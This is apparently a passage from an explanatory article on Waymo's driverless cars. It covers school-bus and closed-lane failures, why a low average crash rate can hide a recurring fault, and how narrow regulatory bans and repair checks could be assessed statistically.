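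In the basic version of the model, no further failures occur while engineers work on a repair. Seven cars drove into closed lanes on a single day in May, which left no time for a repair to prevent the later incidents. Waymo then took its cars off the freeways, as the model requires. Despite the school-bus fault, however, it kept its cars on the road during school hours.

None of the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes caused a collision, which suggests that p_acc is fairly low. But at 95 per cent confidence, the chance of a collision in each incident could still be as high as 24 per cent. The evidence is even weaker if the three incidents on 9 November had a common cause. Confirming Bishop's figure of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless incidents.

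### A low average with a recurring failure

Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show that its cars are safe around school buses or roadworks. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, and the comparison excludes freeways. Even a serious accident would barely change the average. One more serious-injury crash on city streets would have raised the count from three to four and lowered the reduction from 95 to 93 per cent. Ten more instead of one would have lowered it to 78 per cent.

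The recalls are also compatible with the average. Waymo estimates that its cars now have about 13 fewer injury crashes each week than human drivers would over the same distance. If a regulator took the whole fleet off the road because of the school buses, and the passengers travelled in ordinary cars instead, injury crashes would rise by roughly that number each week.

A regulator can avoid much of this downside by restricting only the activity in which the failure recurs. California's ban covers freeways but not Waymo's service on other streets. The Austin school district's request was similarly narrow, applying only to the hours when children were using the buses. Whether granting it would have protected the children depends on how often human drivers pass stopped buses. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, but a fair comparison would need the number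 of violations per bus encountered for both human drivers and Waymo's cars.

A repair to a frequent failure can be checked without hundreds of millions of miles of driving. California will keep its ban until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. In the autumn, Waymo's fleet entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days. At the same mileage, and if the incidents were independent, 11 days without an entry would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 110 days would show a tenfold improvement. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with people behind the wheel, but a smaller test fleet would need more time. It would also have to meet closed lanes as often as the full fleet did, and its observers would have to record every entry the software would have made if they had not intervened.
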